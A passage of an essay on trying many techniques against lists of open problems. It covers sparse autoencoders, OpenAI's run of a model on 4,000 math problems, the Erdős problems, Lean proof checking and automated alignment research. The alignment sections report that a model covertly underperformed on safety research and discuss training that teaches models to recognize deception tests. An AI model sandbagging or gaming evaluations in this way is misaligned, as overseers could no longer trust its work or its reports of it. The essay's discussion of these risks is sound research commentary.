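The drop in AUC when the team used reconstructed activations is direct evidence for the second explanation. That would normally be a reason to try again later, but the linear probe already scored 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts, so even a perfect autoencoder could add almost nothing on this test. The probe's success is a better reason to drop this pairing than the autoencoder's failure. If every method had failed, an autoencoder that came close to working would deserve another trial.

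Trying again can also take much less work than the first attempt. Smith and colleagues point out that a failed trial provides a test for later versions of the technique. Other researchers had found autoencoders worse than simple methods at removing knowledge about biological weapons from a model, and their experiment became part of a standard benchmark for new autoencoders. The owner of a list could keep the data and code from a failed trial, with a note on the probable cause, and repeat the trial when somebody fixes that cause. For example, the newer Matryoshka autoencoders substantially reduced a known flaw in which specific features take over cases that belong to a more general one. A fix like that would be a stronger reason to repeat the trial than a slightly better reconstruction score.

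The team gave autoencoder research a lower priority but kept autoencoders as one of its tools. It said it might return to the research if there were significant progress on autoencoders' core problems. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, by the researchers who ran the 113-task study, similarly called it reasonable to continue with a promising direction, but warned against treating this as evidence that current autoencoders are great. In January 2026, *Automated interp Research Agenda* cited the limits of autoencoder features as a possible reason to question and edit models in ordinary language instead.

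Part of a technique can also be useful after the whole has failed. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a response to both Google DeepMind and Gao, proposes training an AI assistant to predict a model's behavior from its activations. One half of the assistant compresses the activations into a short list of concepts, and the other half predicts the behavior from that list alone. People can read the list to see what evidence the assistant used, whether or not the model itself uses those concepts.

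Marks would try autoencoders on a different kind of problem, where researchers know that a model relies on a misleading cue but have no data that separates the cue from what they want the model to learn. His group tested this on a model that guessed people's professions from their biographies and relied partly on gender. The group reduced the bias by finding and removing gender-related features, without using any examples labeled by gender. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Marks took this to mean that the task was easier than he had thought, and he became less confident that the method would work on more complicated cues. He still thinks interpretability could in principle solve problems of this kind, where almost no other technique has a chance.

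## AI systems that try every problem on a list

In every trial described so far, a person spent a minute, an evening or two weeks on the problem. An AI system can make the attempts instead. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and on October 6, 2026, the company posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of the problems, about 9%. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

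### One pass over 4,000 problems

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. The full solutions cover about 6% of all the problems it tried. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by searching through cases, so most of the results needed a general argument.

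An average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of this at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts took as long as the successful ones, each result took 32 hours of computing and cost between $1,100 and $11,000. In the earlier cost model, each hit took a person 74 working days.

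At the same success rate, someone who ran the AI model once on twelve problems of this kind could expect 1.1 results. That is close to the cost model's 1.2 matches a year, though the agreement is partly luck. A second run would probably yield much less, because the AI model would already have failed on the remaining problems.

A few problems got more than a single short attempt. In one manuscript, the model proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, and mathematicians had previously ruled them out in only a thin sliver of that region. Leech and colleagues infer that OpenAI used far more than three hours of computing, because it did not get this result by its standard procedure.

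In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer reported that one of his own tricks appears in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Like Rota, he thinks mathematicians have only a few tricks. This one replaces a manifold, a space that looks flat from close up, with a related object from ergodic theory, which studies the long-run behavior of changing systems. Sauer had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended their work. Both papers also appear in the solutions.

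These look like hits in Rota's sense. Sauer was stunned even though he already knew that the trick worked in unexpected places. One person can try a favorite trick only on the problems they happen to meet, while the model could draw on many people's tricks for each of 4,000 problems.

### The Erdős problems

Mathematicians had already spent a year trying AI models on a shared list of Paul Erdős's problems. Erdős posed more than a thousand during his career, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them on a website that marks each one as open or solved. Whenever a company releases a stronger model, people try it on the open problems.

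In the first big announcement, in October 2025, OpenAI vice president Kevin Weil wrongly claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. The model had found existing papers that contained the solutions, as Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash* recounts. Bloom explained that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. Weil's post disappeared, and other OpenAI researchers deleted or revised theirs.

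This was embarrassing for OpenAI, but it would have been good news for anyone who had one of those ten problems on a list. A person can keep a problem for years after somebody has published a solution in an obscure journal or under another name. It now makes sense to have a model search the literature for each problem before trying new techniques on it.

By January 2026 models were also producing solutions of their own. Neel Somani, a software engineer, pasted a problem into ChatGPT, came back 15 minutes later to a full solution, and had it formally checked. Slashdot's *AI Models Are Starting To Crack High-Level Math Problems* quotes this story from TechCrunch. TechCrunch counted 15 Erdős problems that had moved from open to solved since Christmas, with AI credited in 11 of the solutions. The mathematician Terence Tao, who kept a stricter tally, counted eight problems on which AI had made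 meaningful progress by itself and six on which it had found earlier research and built on it.

In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Erdős had made 80 years earlier about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Bloom, quoted in Marcus's *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, thought the model had succeeded in a familiar way, by "persevering down the paths that a human may have dismissed" as a waste of time, with a vast array of technical machinery to draw on. Under the cost model, it made sense to skip doubtful leads because each false one took a day of the list owner's time. There is much less reason to skip a lead when an AI model can follow it overnight for a few hundred dollars.

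OpenAI resolved Erdős problems 146 and 180 in August, as part of its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Willison (2026) noted the same day that the company had not reported how many other problems it had tried without success. A Mastodon commenter, theHigherGeometer (2026), later passed on a rumor that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems, which would mean a success rate of 2%. Without the number of attempts, ten solutions reveal little about how often a model succeeds, just as Hamming's examples of great scientists reveal little about how well keeping a list works. OpenAI did publish the number of attempts in October, which makes its 9% success rate more informative than a longer list of successes would have been.

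Even so, the rates from different months don't measure progress very well, because the choice of problems may affect them as much as the model does. OpenAI picked the August problems because there had been no advance on their main questions for at least a decade, and the October list was different. Leech and colleagues mention that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%, five times the October figure.

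### What is left for the owner of the list

A list for an AI model can include as many problems as someone is willing to pay to have it try, and they don't have to be anyone's favorites. Each better model serves as a new technique, so the list's owner can run it on the whole list again and no longer needs to read widely to find the right trick. The roughly 3,600 problems on which OpenAI reported no result are an obvious list for its next model.

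OpenAI also tests its models on open problems during development to find out how good the technique is, much as Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 tasks to judge sparse autoencoders. A company with this aim will prefer problems that make a good test, which may not be the ones whose solutions people most need.

Someone still has to decide which problems are worth trying, though models can help with this too. Leech and colleagues checked the October results against an AI-ranked list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics and found that OpenAI's model had apparently proved 90 of them. That is 18%, twice the overall rate, so important problems do not seem to have been harder for the model than the others, and may have been easier because people have written more about them.

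The change is not entirely welcome to people who enjoyed working on their problems. Jake Boggan, whose comment Willison (2026) reproduced, had worked on Barnette's conjecture on and off for 24 years while employed in many different fields. The conjecture says that on any polyhedron of a certain class, one can walk along the edges, visit every corner exactly once and return to the start. Boggan had spent thousands of hours on it and thought for a few days last summer that he had solved it. He later saw a proof in OpenAI's release, and compared the feeling to hearing that a former girlfriend had died suddenly.

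Boggan had done almost what Rota recommends, keeping a favorite problem for decades and returning to it between other things. The model gave him the answer, which may be enough if he mainly wanted to know it. But famous conjectures are no longer a good choice for someone who wants to find the answer himself, because each new model will probably reach them before he does. Problems that nobody else has written down are safer, as they were when the competition was only human.

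The solutions also create work, because somebody has to understand each proof before trying any technique it may contain on a standing list. At one proof a week, a person would need about seven years to get through all 372 results. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that mathematicians who understood all the new ideas in them could use those ideas for many other things. OpenAI plans to pay for workshops and conferences on the major results, and the mathematicians advising the company call the release "the beginning, not the completion" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*). Models can also understand and reuse the new ideas, and four other papers in the release already cite the result on the zeta function.

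### Checking the answers

A model that tries 4,000 problems can produce thousands of wrong proofs, more than experts have time to read. OpenAI had met this difficulty on a much smaller scale in February 2026, when it ran a model on the ten research problems in the First Proof challenge. Correctness was hard to establish without expert review, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026).

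Formal proofs reduce this work. A formal proof is one that has passed an exhaustive check against the basic rules of logic and the foundations of mathematics, nearly always by computer (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs, and the code will not compile if a step does not follow.

About 45% of OpenAI's manuscripts came with some Lean code. The day after the release, the company withdrew three of the others. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that one contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and that the other two relied on the same construction. Within four days OpenAI had also repaired 14 more, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Mistakes can spread quickly when a model builds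 on its own work. For example, one manuscript proves that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof depends on two other new results from the same release.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that someone first has to make sure the statement in the Lean code is the theorem in the paper. Xena gives a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem for whole numbers that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is therefore a solution. Lean accepts the statement because its meaning is clear, even though it is false. No proof of it could compile, so this mistake would be found. A mistake that made the theorem easier could be worse, since the proof would then compile and show less than people thought.

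Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that have Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main result. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered these main results. Xena has no reason to think that the remaining code will fail any of the tests, but by mid-November people had not carried them all out.

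The checks can be demanding. The AI-written Lean proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, needs about 5,600 lines of definitions just to state the theorem. Xena's author had not met anyone who had carefully gone through all of them. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, because a mistaken definition would probably have made the theorem false and so impossible to prove. When Anthropic asked him to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory on the 13 million lines, and he needed a machine with 96 processor cores.

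Still, reading a statement takes far less time than reading a proof. In the cost model, false leads took up nine-tenths of the owner's time and the initial checks one-tenth. A proof checker removes most of the false leads, which is a large part of why it makes sense to try thousands of problems. More than half of the manuscripts came without code, so people still have to read their arguments. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) reported fears that such releases will overwhelm peer review.

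### Alignment problems with a score

It is less clear whether the method works outside mathematics. A day after the October release, Marcus (2026) suggested in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that the model might be a real step toward general intelligence or might just exploit computers' ability to check proofs. He also complained that nobody knew the failure rate, although OpenAI had published the number of problems it tried. His main point, about automatic checking, matters for alignment because many alignment problems, though not all, lack an automatic test.

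AI systems have already done well on problems that have a test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The list had ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

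This is the closest alignment has come to OpenAI's 4,000 problems. When a failure is measurable, an agent can try a method, check the score and try another without waiting for a person to judge the result. But reducing a failure is easier than proving a theorem, so ten out of ten is not comparable with 9%. Somebody also had to notice each failure and find a way to measure it before the agents could start, and nobody has done that for the problems on many published alignment lists.

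A score is also weaker evidence than a proof. An agent that tries hundreds of methods and keeps the best will sometimes keep one that scored well by luck, as happened with some of the autoencoder probes that Kantamneni and colleagues selected. New test questions would expose most of these lucky methods, but not a method that improves the score without improving the behavior, such as training that teaches a model to recognize tests for deception. Small models may be less able to recognize tests than the models people worry about, so a method that works on small models needs another trial on larger ones, using a measure the agents have never seen.

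### Proposals that only people can judge

For most alignment proposals, no test exists yet, so someone has to judge whether the idea is any good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI models do this by asking them to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of safety proposals. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Wang (2026) repeated the test on three newer models in November for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored near 50%, the rate expected from guessing, and the third scored below that.

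With only 92 pairs, the scores are imprecise. A model that guessed at random would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the best model's 60% may have been mostly luck, especially since it was the highest of several scores. For the same reason, the November results don't show that models got worse. The gap between models and people is harder to explain by luck, since random guessing would almost never reach 77%. The newer models were far better than their predecessors at mathematics and programming, but there is no sign that this helped them judge safety research.

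The labels are the experts' opinions. If people match them only about 77% of the time, many of the pairs must be close or controversial, and the experts could share a mistaken view about which kind of work will matter. A model with better judgment than the experts would lose points whenever it disagreed with them. This seems unlikely to explain scores near 50%, but nobody can rule it out, because there are no known correct answers to compare the labels with.

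Weak judgment matters more as the number of attempts grows. Suppose a model writes 4,000 alignment proposals and, as in mathematics, 372 of them are sound. A reviewer who recognizes 90% of the sound proposals and accepts 10% of the rest would approve 335 good proposals and 363 bad ones. More than half of the approved proposals would be wrong, even though this reviewer is much better than any model in the TASTE experiments. A proof checker in the reviewer's place would accept hardly any of the bad ones, provided the formal statements were correct.

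In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI found that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. An attempt may therefore fail because the model held back, not because the problem is hard, so crossing a technique off the list after one failure could be a mistake. Repeating the attempt with a different developer's model would be a reasonable precaution.

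A model could already attempt the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) technical questions about rare catastrophic behavior, and if an answer is a theorem, Lean could check the proof. ARC's problem of detecting outputs that look good for the wrong reasons is still too vague for this. A researcher with that problem on a list would probably gain more from spending a month looking for a precise version than from having a model attempt the vague one a thousand times.

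Proof checkers should particularly help Dalrymple's Guaranteed-Safe AI, since the proofs it requires will get easier to find and check as models improve. The remaining difficulty, also present in Xena's version of Fermat's Last Theorem, is that a proof is useful only if it proves the right statement. A mathematician who reads the two lines of Lean can notice that zero should not be allowed, because mathematicians agree on what the theorem says. Nobody has an agreed statement of what ruling out catastrophe means, so a specification for it can't be checked in the same way.
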